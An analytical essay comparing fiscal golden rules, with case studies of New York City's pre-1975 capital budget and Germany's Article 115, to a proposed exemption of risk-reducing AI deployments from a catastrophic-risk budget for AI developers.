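# Golden rules that exempt public investment, as precedent for exempting risk-reducing AI deployments

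## What a golden rule exempts, and what an AI exemption would exempt

A golden rule is a fiscal rule under which a government may borrow to invest but must cover its current spending from revenue. Current spending goes on things a government uses up within the year, such as salaries, benefits and medicines. Capital spending, or investment, creates or improves an asset that lasts longer, such as a road, a school or a water main. New York City, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore have each made a similar distinction in their budgets. Spending classified as investment is exempt from the limit on borrowing, so officials have a reason to classify spending that way.

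A similar exemption could arise in AI regulation. Some researchers want a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that AI developers may create. Such a ceiling would also hold back AI systems that protect people, for instance by finding security holes in software before attackers do, and the developers of those systems could fairly argue for exempting them. Governments' decades of experience with fiscal limits that exempt public investment are a precedent, both for what such an exemption can achieve and for how people use it to cover spending it was not meant for.

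### Deficits, debt and fiscal rules

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it raises, and it borrows the difference. Its debt is what it still owes from all its past borrowing. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the United Kingdom's independent fiscal forecaster, expects the public sector to raise £1,316 billion and spend £1,449 billion in 2026-27, a deficit of £133 billion (*Brief guide to the public finances*, 2026). It expects debt of around £3.1 trillion, or 95.5 percent of national income.

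The OBR also reports the current deficit, which leaves out net investment and comes to £41 billion. The current balance, which is revenue minus current spending, is therefore minus £41 billion. The remaining £92 billion of borrowing pays for net investment. An ordinary deficit limit applies to the whole £133 billion, while a golden rule exempts the £92 billion and applies only to the £41 billion.

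A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on the deficit, the debt, spending or revenue. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, counted 122 economies with at least one such rule at the end of 2024, more than double the number at the start of the century. Governments adopt these rules to constrain themselves. The usual explanation, given by the Economics Observatory, a British site on which economists explain policy questions, is "deficit bias", meaning that politicians spend more or tax less than they would if they gave proper weight to the later taxpayers who will have to pay. Most countries with fiscal rules limit the debt, the budget balance or both. The European Union's deficit ceiling of 3 percent of GDP treats a euro spent on a bridge the same as a euro spent on pensions, while a golden rule distinguishes between them.

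### The rule as a formula

The deficit is C + I − R, where C is current spending (including interest on the debt), I is investment and R is revenue.

There are two versions of the golden rule, and they differ in how they treat wear. Roads crack and boilers fail, and depreciation, D, is the value that existing public assets lose in this way over a year. Gross investment is all capital spending, I. Net investment is I − D, the part that adds to the stock of assets and doesn't merely replace what wore out. In its net form the rule says that borrowing may not exceed net investment:

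C + I − R ≤ I − D

Investment appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves an equivalent condition on revenue:

R ≥ C + D

In the net form of the golden rule, revenue must cover current spending and depreciation (D), and the government may borrow only for net additions to public capital. The gross form leaves out D, so revenue need only cover current spending (R ≥ C). Buiter (1999), in *Notes on 'A Code for Fiscal Stability'*, derives both conditions in more detail. In his net version, taxes must cover public consumption, debt interest and depreciation, less any cash the government earns on its assets.

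Because I cancels out, the amount a government invests does not affect whether it complies with the rule. It can double its building programme, borrow the full cost and still comply that year, because the rule limits only part of the deficit. In *A Targeted Golden Rule for Public Investments?*, a study for the European Parliament, Blesse, Dorn and Lay (2023) therefore recommend a golden rule only in combination with a debt rule and a limit on the overall deficit, including investment.

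Buiter shows that the treatment of depreciation greatly affects how much a government can invest under a golden rule. He assumes real growth of 2.5 percent a year, inflation of 2.5 percent, and 5 percent annual depreciation of public assets. If the government borrows as much as the rule allows and wants its debt to settle at no more than 60 percent of GDP, it can invest at most 3 percent of GDP a year under the gross version. Under the net version it can invest up to 9 percent, because taxes cover depreciation. The same investment programme would therefore lead to three times as much debt under the gross rule.

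In *Government Investment and the European Stability and Growth Pact*, Bassetto and Lepetyuk (2007) find that a golden rule corrects the distortion it targets only when it exempts net rather than gross investment. Exempting gross investment may do harm, because it encourages governments to overspend on capital.

### Why exempt investment at all

One argument for exempting public investment is that borrowing divides the bill fairly between generations. A bridge that opens this year will carry traffic for decades. If the government borrows to build it, people who use it in thirty years will help pay for it through the taxes that service the debt, instead of getting it for nothing because this year's taxpayers covered the full price. The British Treasury defended its 1997 golden rule as consistent with "the principle of fairness between generations."

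Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, thought the rule "without merit," and his criticism is strongest against the fairness argument. Generations pay and receive through the whole budget, including pensions and schools as well as bridges, so nobody can judge the fairness of a single loan and project in isolation. A project that looks unfair by itself may offset an unfairness elsewhere in the budget. He also attacked the intuition that borrowing to invest is prudent because investment pays for itself. A toll road may do so, but a park or museum brings in little or no cash, however much people value it, and the government must eventually raise taxes or cut other spending to repay the loan.

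Bassetto and Lepetyuk find that favouring long-lived investment makes sense, but that treating all spending alike probably causes only a modest distortion in Europe, where rates of population growth, mortality and mobility are low. This is likely because, when few people arrive, leave or die in a given year, most of those who pay for a bridge will still be there to use it.

The other main argument is that when a deficit limit binds, governments cut investment because it is the easiest thing to cut. A minister who postpones a road that hasn't been started takes away no one's job or pension, and the damage shows up years later, perhaps under a different minister. On this view, a plain deficit limit would lead governments to meet their targets by letting the capital stock run down. Blesse and colleagues describe what looks like this pattern in the European Union. In the 2010s, the countries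 with the highest debts had negative net investment on average, meaning that they did not fully replace what wore out, while they devoted a larger share of GDP to other spending than countries with lower debts did. But Blesse and colleagues blame political choices rather than the fiscal rules, and the research on whether exemptions protect investment is mixed.

The Treasury also argued on efficiency grounds that a golden rule would keep governments from sacrificing worthwhile investment to current spending or lower taxes. Buiter called this a non sequitur, because a project is worth building if its social return covers its social cost, and that test does not determine whether to finance it with taxes or loans. The economics seems right, but it does not quite refute the Treasury's argument, which rests on a guess that politicians under pressure cut investment first rather than on a theory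 of optimal finance. If that guess is correct, an exemption might help even though an ideal government would not need one.

### Moving two across the line

Both arguments depend on being able to tell investment from other spending. Buiter considered the distinction fundamental but "fraught with ambiguities," citing health and education spending as examples, and he noted the scope for window dressing. The EU's accounting standard counts buildings, machinery, weapons, software and databases as fixed investment, but not teachers' salaries. Blesse and colleagues point out that education could count as investment under a broader definition because it raises long-term growth, but they recommend a narrow one to give governments less room to label other expenses as investment.

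For example, a government might have revenue of 100, current spending of 102 and investment of 5. If we ignore depreciation for now, total spending is 107, so the deficit is 7. The current balance is −2, which breaches the golden rule because the government is borrowing 7 and investing only 5.

The government could comply by raising taxes or cutting current spending by 2, either of which would reduce the deficit to 5. Or it could reclassify 2 of road maintenance from current spending to investment, arguing that a resurfaced road lasts for years.

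| | Before | After relabeling | After a real cut of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Current spending | 102 | 100 | 100 |
| Investment | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Current balance | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deficit | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Golden rule met? | No | Yes | Yes |

After the relabeling, the same crews resurface the same roads and the government still borrows 7. Only the current balance has changed, and that is all the rule constrains. Relabeling would not help the government meet a plain deficit limit of 5, because that limit has no exempt category to move spending into.

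The net version of the rule, which counts depreciation, partly protects against relabelling. Suppose the government relabels 2 of maintenance as investment every year and writes each year's amount off evenly over the following ten. Revenue must then cover 0.2 of depreciation in the second year, 0.4 in the third, and the full 2 by the eleventh, when relabelling no longer allows any extra borrowing. By then the government has borrowed 11 more than the rule would otherwise have allowed. Under the gross version, which doesn't count depreciation, the extra borrowing continues at 2 a year for as long as the government keeps relabelling.

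### A risk budget for AI

An AI risk budget would cap the total probability of catastrophe that a developer, or all developers together, may add over a period. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something close to this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes the proposal as a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur per month, for example 1 percent, as judged by outside assessors. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One percent a month compounds to about 11 percent over a year. If five companies were at the cap and their risks were independent, they would together create a risk of nearly 5 percent in a single month. So it matters a good deal whether the cap applies to each developer or to all of them together.

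Some papers on AI risk management already use the word "budget." The fullest case is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which describes a developer's quantified risk tolerance as something the developer may "spend" and divide among different capabilities. A company that wants better coding models, for example, could assign more of its tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks. The framework then turns the tolerance into practical triggers. In its illustration, whose figures it labels fictional, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a certain level of security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million under 1 percent a year. *CENTRY* (2026) uses "risk budget" more narrowly, for the shares of acceptable risk assigned to the datasets, hardware and models within an AI system.

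The commitments that developers have made are looser. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its fourth commitment, as worded at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers set the acceptable level themselves. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable risk tiers in advance and base them on what a model can do, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance as a release decision approaches. But the commitment does not set a common level of acceptable risk, and because it applies to each model separately, it does not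 limit the total risk from a company or the industry.

Developers' own safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, were no more quantitative at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them on how well they define risk tolerance. Almost all scored below 10 percent, and the best, Meta's, scored 22 percent. No developer expressed its tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. OpenAI set a threshold for severe harm of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not make clear how likely such harm would have to be to be unacceptable. Another company set no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

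Work from 2026 suggests that the gap persists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms. It also raises the question of how to track risk accumulating across the industry when some developers measure only marginal risk, roughly what one more model adds to the dangers already present. In October 2026, Gan still treated the monthly cap as a proposal. Neither the EU Code nor the frameworks in the 2025 evaluation contain a binding numerical budget for catastrophic risk, so an exemption from such a budget would apply to a rule that nobody has yet adopted.

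### What the exemption would leave out

A risk-reducing deployment is the use or release of an AI system that someone defends by arguing that it lowers total risk. An exemption modeled on the golden rule would not count these deployments toward the budget's limit.

The definition uses two quantities: added risk, which is the danger that the deployment itself creates, and net risk, which is added risk minus the risk that the deployment removes elsewhere. Net risk can be measured only against a baseline, an assumption about what would have happened without the deployment. Ordinary safeguards lower added risk, so a developer who makes its own model less dangerous needs no exemption to benefit. In Gan's model, for example, the last AI system in the sequence would, without protection, pose a monthly hazard about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research has to bring that down before the system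 can comply. The exemption concerns risk that comes from somewhere else, such as other people's malware or a rival's carelessness.

An example with invented numbers shows the case for an exemption. Suppose the budget allows 10 chances in 10,000 of a catastrophe over a year, and a developer has used 8 of them. It now has a system that finds and repairs flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. Releasing the system would add 3, because criminals could use the same capability for attacks, and remove 5, because many existing weaknesses would be fixed. Total risk would fall by 2. But if the budget counts only added risk, the developer's use of it would rise from 8 to 11, which is over the limit, and the rule would block a release that reduces the danger overall.

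The developer could make room by withdrawing another product that accounts for 1 of its 8. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would have developers divide their allowance considering expected benefits and strategic priorities, and a company's strategic priorities may not include a repair tool that it gives away to hospitals. Customers would complain if a profitable coding assistant were withdrawn, but most of the people the repair tool would have protected don't know it exists. If a binding limit leads companies to give up their least profitable uses first, protective uses could be among the early losses, much as roads not yet built are when a government cuts its budget.

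The fairness argument also has a rough counterpart in AI. The benefits of a defensive release go largely to outsiders, while all of its added risk counts against the developer's allowance. An exemption would remove that penalty, and the developer's count would stay at 8.

All of this depends on the repair tool removing 5 units of risk. If it actually removed only 2, its release would raise total risk by 1, but the developer's count under the exemption would still be 8.

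## New York City's capital budget before the 1975 fiscal crisis

Between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1975, New York City borrowed $2.4 billion for running costs that it had placed in its capital budget. This was legal and had the state legislature's approval. By the end of the period, these costs took up nearly half of the capital budget. In the spring of 1975, investors stopped buying the city's debt.

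### Two budgets and a list of useful lives

The expense budget paid for day-to-day services such as policing, schools and hospitals, and the city had to balance it every year with taxes and state and federal aid. The capital budget paid for streets, bridges, parks and other lasting property. Apart from state and federal contributions, the city funded it by selling long-term bonds, then repaid the principal and interest from the expense budget. The system resembled the net form of a golden rule because, if a bond lasted about as long as the bridge it paid for, taxpayers covered the wear on the bridge as it happened.

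The state constitution barred the city from borrowing for longer than the "period of probable usefulness" of whatever the money bought, and a state statute, the Local Finance Law, listed the period for each purpose. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, investigated the city's bookkeeping after the crisis. They found that in practice the city put an item into its capital budget only if the list gave it a period (SEC 1977). An official who wanted to borrow for something new therefore needed it to be on the list, which the state legislature controlled.

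A separate limit capped the city's debt at 10 percent of the average full value of its taxable property over the previous five years, plus a smaller allowance for housing. Driskell's *Funding the Capital and Expense Budgets* (1977), a master's thesis that grew out of work for the city's commission of inquiry, explains why the city could exceed this limit. The limit exempted debt for projects that officials expected to pay for themselves, and the city also relied heavily on short-term notes. In fiscal 1975 the city owed $12.3 billion against a limit of $8.2 billion, yet officially it could still borrow another $256 million. Blesse and colleagues advise governments to pair a golden rule with a debt limit, but New York's debt limit had its own exemptions.

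### From job training to back pay

The practice began in fiscal 1965 (the city's fiscal year runs from July to June), when the city used $26 million of capital funds for job training. According to Driskell, the reasoning was that training raises a person's earnings for years afterwards, so it builds "human capital" and belongs with other capital spending. That argument is respectable, but the next major extension, a retroactive pay increase for city employees, is much harder to defend because work already done has no remaining useful life over which to spread the cost.

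Driskell attributes the city's borrowing for ongoing costs to the Local Finance Law's loose definition, which allowed borrowing for "various municipal purposes." The state comptroller's office, which audited the city, described a more gradual process in a May 1974 report that the SEC quotes at length. The legislature had passed many separate laws over the years assigning useful lives to particular purposes, and officials had interpreted them more and more broadly. By 1974 the city was issuing bonds for ongoing services, a growing range of education costs and even payments on earlier debt.

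The comptroller's office saw that lasting effects were a faulty test of whether a government should borrow to pay for something. Education, rehabilitation and environmental protection all have effects that far outlast the year in which a government pays for them, so the legislature could eventually let local governments borrow for "virtually all" their spending. The office did not want to limit borrowing to physical projects again, but it objected to borrowing repeatedly for recurring costs. By the office's standard, a training programme that runs every year is current spending, however long its graduates benefit.

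The city could not reclassify its spending without the legislature's approval, but the legislature had reasons to give it. According to Driskell, the city would ask for more state aid and, when it didn't get enough, would ask for permission to raise the money itself, in the name of "home rule." Legislators from the rest of the state thought the city was a spendthrift and assumed that any damage would stay within its five boroughs. Adding an entry to the list of useful lives also cost the state budget nothing, unlike more aid.

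The Citizens Budget Commission, a private group with ties to the real estate industry, compiled the yearly amounts in the table. Its figure for 1975 dates from November 1974, partway through the fiscal year. But the SEC staff broadly confirmed the figures for 1973 to 1975 in its own analysis, and the state comptroller did the same for 1970 to 1975. The revenue and short-term debt figures come from Driskell.

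| Fiscal year | Operating costs charged to capital ($ million) | As a share of the city's total revenue | Short-term debt outstanding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 26 | 0.8% | 526 |
| 1966 | 57 | 1.5% | 467 |
| 1967 | 68 | 1.5% | 635 |
| 1968 | 68 | 1.3% | 693 |
| 1969 | 84 | 1.4% | 747 |
| 1970 | 151 | 2.3% | 1,288 |
| 1971 | 195 | 2.6% | 2,319 |
| 1972 | 225 | 2.6% | 2,650 |
| 1973 | 274 | 2.9% | 2,518 |
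| 1974 | 564 | 5.7% | 3,416 |
| 1975 | 722 | 6.0% | 4,540 |

The relabeling itself may have caused part of the growth. Relabeling the same amount of spending every year eventually stops helping, as it does under a net golden rule. Here the reason is that repayments on earlier loans catch up with the new borrowing, so a city has to borrow more each year than the year before to keep getting relief.

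The relabeled costs also left less money for the public works that the exemption was meant to make room for. Driskell says the city neglected both new construction and the upkeep of what it already owned because so much of the capital budget was going to operating costs. His example is the West Side Highway, which the city let decay.

### What closed the market in 1975

According to *The Long-Term Fiscal Outlook for New York City*, a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the city borrowed whenever its taxes fell short of its operating costs, until the financial community stopped accepting its debt in April 1975. Part of that borrowing paid for operating costs that the city had put in its capital budget. The city also sold too many short-term notes and counted revenue that it had not yet earned or might never collect.

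Governments are meant to use short-term notes to cover spending while they wait for taxes or aid, and to repay them when the money arrives, usually within the year. New York repaid old notes by selling new ones. In fiscal 1975 it issued $8.4 billion of notes and only $0.9 billion of long-term bonds, by Driskell's figures. The bonds that financed a 1970 training programme came due gradually over the following years, but a city that has to replace billions of dollars of notes every year cannot repay them if lenders refuse to buy new ones, even briefly.

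The notes depended on optimistic revenue figures. Until 1965 the city could not borrow against taxes that weren't due within the fiscal year. A state law lifted the restriction that year, and the city assured legislators that it would borrow about $50 million more in 1965 and that its borrowing power would not grow afterward. By June 1974 it had $298 million of these notes outstanding. In 1973 the city council moved the billing date for water charges, which let the city count eighteen months of charges in a twelve-month budget and added $52.5 million on paper. The city also budgeted for property taxes as if every owner would pay, though by fiscal 1975 almost a tenth of the levy went uncollected in the year it was due. It did not count wages as an expense until it paid them.

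The SEC staff blamed this mismatch for hiding the city's accumulated deficit. In August 1975 the Municipal Assistance Corporation, which the state had created to borrow on the city's behalf, put the deficit at almost $2.6 billion. A year later the estimate passed $5 billion, once it included pension liabilities and other charges. The city had charged $2.4 billion of operating costs to capital, nearly as much as the first estimate. But the state comptroller's office had reported on that practice almost a year before the market closed to the city, while the corporation published its deficit figure only afterwards.

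These numbers suggest that the notes determined when the crisis came and that the revenue figures helped the city keep borrowing for as long as it did, though they don't show what percentage of the blame each practice deserves. The capital budget did slower damage, because each year's relabeled costs added debt service to later budgets.

People who have studied the crisis disagree about how much this bookkeeping mattered. The SEC staff called the city's budgeting, accounting and financing practices "one of the fundamental factors" in its difficulties, but allowed that some may have had no direct effect on the crisis. Driskell goes further and calls the city's debt policies the primary cause of the market's refusal to lend to the city. The four policies he names are charging operating costs to capital, borrowing up to the legal maximum, and two abuses of short-term notes. He thinks investors'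 distrust of the city's management was perhaps more important than any fear that it would default.

The city's commission of inquiry, the Temporary Commission on City Finances, took nearly the opposite view. It concluded that the city's problems were "not essentially fiscal" in the summary of its final report, which Driskell appends to his thesis. Middle-class residents had left, poorer ones had arrived, and employment had fallen from 3.8 million in 1969 to under 3.2 million in 1977. The state also made the city pay a quarter of the cost of welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for the poor. Tabb (2025), in *The NYC Fiscal Crisis*, also points to the movement of capital, jobs and people. He criticises the usual practice of dating the crisis from early 1975, when the Urban Development Corporation, a state agency, defaulted on its debt.

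The structural account persuasively explains why the city's spending outran its revenue. It explains less well how a city with a balanced-budget rule could run that gap for ten years, and the bookkeeping must be a large part of the answer. The commission itself listed the city's political process, including its debt policies, as one of three underlying causes.

### The ten-year phase-out

The legislature had approved the practice of paying operating costs from the capital budget, but in 1975 it ordered the city to stop. The law that created the Municipal Assistance Corporation gave the city ten years to move these costs back into the expense budget. According to Driskell, the agencies monitoring the city thought an immediate stop was impossible. The figures support this view, since the city would have had to find about $700 million in a single year, about 6 percent of its revenue, when nobody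 would lend to it.

In February 1976 the state comptroller replaced the old test with a directive that limited the capital budget to spending on building or acquiring "major permanent facilities or additions having a relatively long life." Under this definition the city could borrow to pay the people who designed or built a school, but not the people who worked in it afterwards.

Outsiders also gained power over the city's whole budget. The state set up an Emergency Financial Control Board that could reject the city's financial decisions. The board spent much of its time on labor contracts, since wages were the city's largest cost. The federal government lent the city up to $2.3 billion a year on condition that the city repay each loan within the same fiscal year, and the Treasury wanted an independent audit of the city's accounts before renewing the loans.

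Federal auditors soon checked whether the city was applying the new definition honestly. GAO's *Analysis of Operating Expenses in New York City's Fiscal Year 1978* (1977) examined a capital budget of $1.031 billion, of which the city had classified $643 million as operating costs. The auditors found another $18.9 million that should have been classified as operating costs, and they could not classify a further $8.3 million because the city lacked the paperwork. City officials accepted $5.5 million of the correction and disputed $13.4 million, but the city and state comptrollers' offices both agreed with the auditors on every item. The error was about 3 percent of the operating costs the city had identified, which is small, especially since GAO applied stricter criteria than many other municipalities may have been using.

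Operating costs in the capital budget fell only from $722 million in fiscal 1975 to a planned $643 million in fiscal 1978, while their share of the budget rose from nearly half to 62 percent. The 1978 plan left $388 million for real investment, roughly half of what the 1975 figures imply. The city could hardly have sold bonds for new bridges in those years whatever its accounting rules, but the drop in investment fits the argument that governments under pressure cut investment first.

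GAO's later review, *New York City's Fiscal Problems*, found that the city had steadily reduced its operating deficits since 1976, though its subtitle described "a long road" ahead. By 1987 the city had met the conditions for ending the control board's power to veto its budgets. But thirty years after the crisis, Empire Center's *Gotham's Fiscal Crisis* portrayed a city that still went from one budget crunch to the next.

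The separation between the two budgets seems to have lasted better. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Analysis of the Mayor's Executive Budget Capital Plan For 2001-2004* places salaries, rent, utilities, pens and pencils in the expense budget. It describes how the system should work and is not an audit, but the rule it describes differs sharply from the earlier use of bonds for back pay.

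The legislature has since overridden the outside accounting standard at least once. Statement 49, issued by the national body that sets accounting rules for state and local governments, treats most pollution cleanup as current spending. New York General Municipal Law's *Treatment of Capital Costs and Restricted Fund Balances* (2019) lets New York City treat cleanup costs as capital if they would have qualified without Statement 49. The newer version of the section, New York State law's *Treatment of capital costs and certain fund balances*, keeps the exception. The exception is narrow, and there is a fair case for it, since a city that removes asbestos while renovating a school ends up with a building it can use for decades.

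## Germany's investment-based borrowing limit, 1969 to 2009

New York's legislature could widen the city's capital budget by passing a law, whereas Germany put its borrowing limit in its constitution, the Basic Law, which parliament can amend only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. But the article that set the limit left the details to ordinary legislation, and for twenty years no law defined investment.

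From 1969, Article 115 barred the federal government from borrowing more than the investment spending planned in its budget, except to avert "a disturbance of the overall economic equilibrium." A 1967 law described that equilibrium as stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth. The exception reflected the Keynesian view that governments should borrow more in a slump to support demand. Article 115 also let parliament use an ordinary law to exempt federal special funds, which hold money outside the main budget. Most German states (Länder) had similar borrowing limits in their constitutions.

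The 1949 version of the limit allowed borrowing only for extraordinary needs, and normally only for projects that would pay for themselves commercially. According to *Staatsverschuldung wirksam begrenzen* (2007), a report by the Sachverständigenrat, the panel of five economists that advises the German government, officials read those terms so broadly that they did little to restrict borrowing. The panel thought the switch to "investment" could be seen as a tightening. Truger's *Implementing the Golden Rule for Public Investment in Europe* (2015) describes it as a loosening. Both readings are reasonable, because the old wording was strict but officials applied it loosely.

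### The 1989 ruling and the definition it produced

The federal budget for 1981 authorised borrowing that exceeded planned investment by nearly DM 1.9 billion. The opposition Christian Democrats challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the budget in April 1989.

The Court gave parliament some latitude in judging whether the economy was disturbed. But as the Sachverständigenrat summarises the judgment, parliament had to show that the disturbance was serious and lasting, that it intended the extra borrowing to correct the disturbance, and how it expected this to work. It also had to say whether official advisers such as the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, agreed. Pointing to unemployment that was as high as before would not be enough to justify the borrowing.

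The Court also criticised parliament for never defining investment and told it to do so. Parliament could make the definition narrower than existing practice but not wider. Adding education or defence would defeat the purpose of the article, which was to stop current borrowing from constraining later parliaments.

The government chose to keep the existing practice. Its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (1990), turned the categories that officials already used into law:

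| Counted as investment | Details |
|---|---|
| Construction | Excludes military facilities |
| Equipment and other movable goods | Excludes military equipment and items booked as administrative costs |
| Land and buildings | Covers purchases |
| Shareholdings, securities and other financial assets | Includes new capital for companies |
| Loans | Whatever the borrower does with the money |
| Payments on guarantees | Covers debts the government had guaranteed |
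| Grants to others | Only for the purposes listed above |

Construction, equipment and land are investment in the ordinary sense, and the case for counting shareholdings is that they change what the state owns. Guarantee payments are harder to defend. If a company defaulted on a government-guaranteed loan, the government's payment to the bank raised the federal borrowing limit. The federal government argued that some guarantees support investment and that it acquires a claim against the defaulter, but a claim on a company that has just defaulted may not be worth much.

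Germany's definition of investment was stricter on education than New York's. The government said that nobody could cleanly divide education spending into investment and consumption, and that including it would weaken the limit. The Sachverständigenrat later reached the same conclusion for a different reason. It accepted that knowledge and skills are productive capital, but estimated that they depreciate so fast that little net investment would remain to justify borrowing for teachers' pay.

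The government also rejected a narrower definition of investment, arguing, among other things, that the existing one formed the basis of the national accounts. The two matched only loosely, because the national accounts counted only physical investment and subtracted sales of land and equipment from purchases, as the Bundesbank (1999) explained. The only restriction the government accepted was to subtract grants it received from others for its own investment.

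### Borrowing more while owning less

Article 115 compared borrowing with gross investment, so wear on existing assets did not reduce the limit. German budget statistics record payments, and wear involves no payment. But the Bundesbank noted that repairs above a certain value counted as investment. Replacing a roof therefore raised the borrowing limit, even though the old roof's decay had not lowered it.

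Asset sales did not reduce the limit either. Suppose a government raises 100 in taxes and sells shares for 10. It spends 110 on salaries, benefits and interest and invests 20, so it must borrow 20. Its older assets lose 25 in value that year through wear.

| | Limit on gross investment | Limit on net investment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment spending | 20 | 20 |
| Less asset sales | Not subtracted | −10 |
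| Less depreciation | Not subtracted | −25 |
| Most the government may borrow | 20 | −15 |

Borrowing of 20 is the most the gross limit allows. Yet the government's assets have shrunk by 15 and its debt has grown by 20, so it is 35 worse off. The net limit, which follows the formula the Sachverständigenrat proposed, would have required the government to repay 15 of old debt, leaving its net worth unchanged.

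Financial assets offered a more direct way around the limit. A government could borrow 10 to buy shares, which counted as investment, then sell them the next year and spend the proceeds on salaries. It would have met the limit in both years but ended up with 10 of new debt and no shares.

Asset sales helped the federal government meet the limit, according to the federal finance ministry's *Notwendigkeit und Inhalt einer neuen Schuldenregelung im Grundgesetz* (BMF 2008). The 2008 budget planned for about €9 billion from privatisations and other financial transactions, after subtracting the spending on them. Andel (1998), in *Wie über Vermögensveräußerungen der Zweck des Art. 115 Abs. 1 Satz 2*, had objected that asset sales defeated the purpose of the article. The ministry also criticised counting grants as investment, because the government that pays a grant does not own what it finances.

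Germany's limit applied to net borrowing, so the federal government could replace maturing loans with new ones without using up any of its allowance. New York, by contrast, had to repay its long-term bonds from the expense budget.

### The 2007 ruling

The federal budget for 2004 authorised borrowing of €29.3 billion against planned investment of €24.6 billion. A supplementary budget late that year raised borrowing to €43.5 billion and left investment unchanged, so borrowing exceeded the limit by more than 75 percent. The government relied on the exception for a disturbed economy.

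293 Christian Democrat and Free Democrat members of parliament challenged the budget in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the government now routinely used what the constitution allowed only as an exception. They also accused it of knowingly budgeting with wrong figures, including a forecast of €3.5 billion from the Bundesbank's profit, which it later cut to €248 million.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the budget in July 2007. According to its press release, *Action of CDS/CSU and FDP against Federal Budget 2004 unsuccessful* (2007), growth in 2004 was too weak to raise employment, and further savings might have made the situation worse, so parliament's decision to borrow more was justifiable.

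The judges said that the 1990 law had "only formally satisfied" their earlier demand for a definition of investment, since it repeated the old administrative categories. They acknowledged serious doubts about whether the definition was constitutional but did not resolve them, because the 2004 budget had exceeded even the generous limit and a tighter definition would only have increased the excess. By this reasoning, the court did not need to rule on the definition when a government used the exception to exceed the limit. A challenge to a budget just within the gross limit would have been a better test of the definition.

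The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless concluded that Article 115 had not worked as a limit on borrowing, and saw "scarcely any doubt" that the constitution needed revision. It wanted a mechanism that would make governments compensate for extra borrowing over several years, but left the design to parliament.

Three judges dissented. Udo Di Fabio and Rudolf Mellinghoff wrote that the majority's interpretation deprived the limit of any effect. In their view, investment meant measures that increase the value of federal assets, so depreciation and asset sales should count as negative investment. They also found too little evidence of a disturbance in 2004. They would have given parliament a deadline to define investment properly and present a plan for reducing the debt. Herbert Landau thought the Court should have ruled out the 1990 definition for future budgets. He argued that only net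 investment can benefit the economy beyond the current period.

### How much of the debt came from the definition

German public debt rose from 17 percent of GDP in 1970 to nearly 68 percent by the time the Sachverständigenrat reported in 2007. Truger puts its peak at about 80 percent in 2010. These figures cover the Länder and municipalities as well as the federal government, so they overstate what Article 115 alone permitted.

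The federal government exceeded its investment limit in seven of the fifteen years from 1992 to 2006, according to tables by Groneck that Truger cites. The German Council of Economic Experts (Sachverständigenrat) thought that governments had used the exception allowing this far too often. Truger disagrees, because the economy was producing below capacity in six of those seven years and slowing in the other. He finds a similar pattern for the whole public sector, whose deficit exceeded gross investment in 19 of the 44 years from 1970 to 2013. Only one of those cases, in 1991, seems to him clearly unjustified.

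Truger's figures suggest that governments mostly went over the limit in bad times. They do not show that every bad year met the constitutional test, because an economy can easily spend half its years below capacity, and the Court had said in 1989 that ordinary fluctuations were not a disturbance. Truger also relied on estimates of economic slack from 2014, which the governments did not have at the time.

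In 2004, the investment limit permitted €24.6 billion of borrowing and the exception covered the remaining €18.9 billion. A net definition of investment would have left more for the exception to cover, but by the Court's reasoning the government could still have borrowed the full €43.5 billion.

The definition of investment mattered more in ordinary years, when it was the only constraint. By the BMF's figures, the limit allowed between €20 billion and €30 billion of borrowing a year in the 2000s, in strong years as well as weak ones. Article 115 did not expressly require governments to repay in a boom what they had borrowed in a slump. The BMF also warned that a government could hide permanent spending in a stimulus programme. This would be relabeling spending to fit the exception instead of the definition of investment.

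Truger attributes more than €290 billion of debt to German unification and €388 billion to the bank rescues of 2008 to 2010, together about 26 percent of GDP in 2010. He argues that the investment rule was not to blame for this debt. That seems right about the rule's definition of investment. But the unification debt built up in federal special funds, the kind of body that Article 115 allowed parliament to exempt, so the article was also too loose about which bodies it covered.

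### Why the rule went, and the case for a better one

In March 2007 a commission from both chambers of parliament began work on new borrowing limits. The Sachverständigenrat, Germany's council of economic experts, had prepared a report for this reform. The council faulted the existing limit for its broad definition of investment, its vague exception and its lack of timely penalties, but wanted to keep exempting investment, net of depreciation, asset sales and grants from other public bodies. Its plan would have set separate limits on borrowing in downturns and imposed a surtax to pay off persistent overruns. One of the council's five members, Peter Bofinger, refused to support the core of the plan.

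The panel didn't see why refusing to exempt any investment would solve the problem of defining it. A rule with no exemption in effect treats public investment as having no productive value, which is certainly wrong, and the panel preferred an estimate that was roughly right. This argument answers concerns about measurement error well, but it is weaker against concerns about relabeling, because governments gain nothing by relabeling spending as investment under a limit without exemptions.

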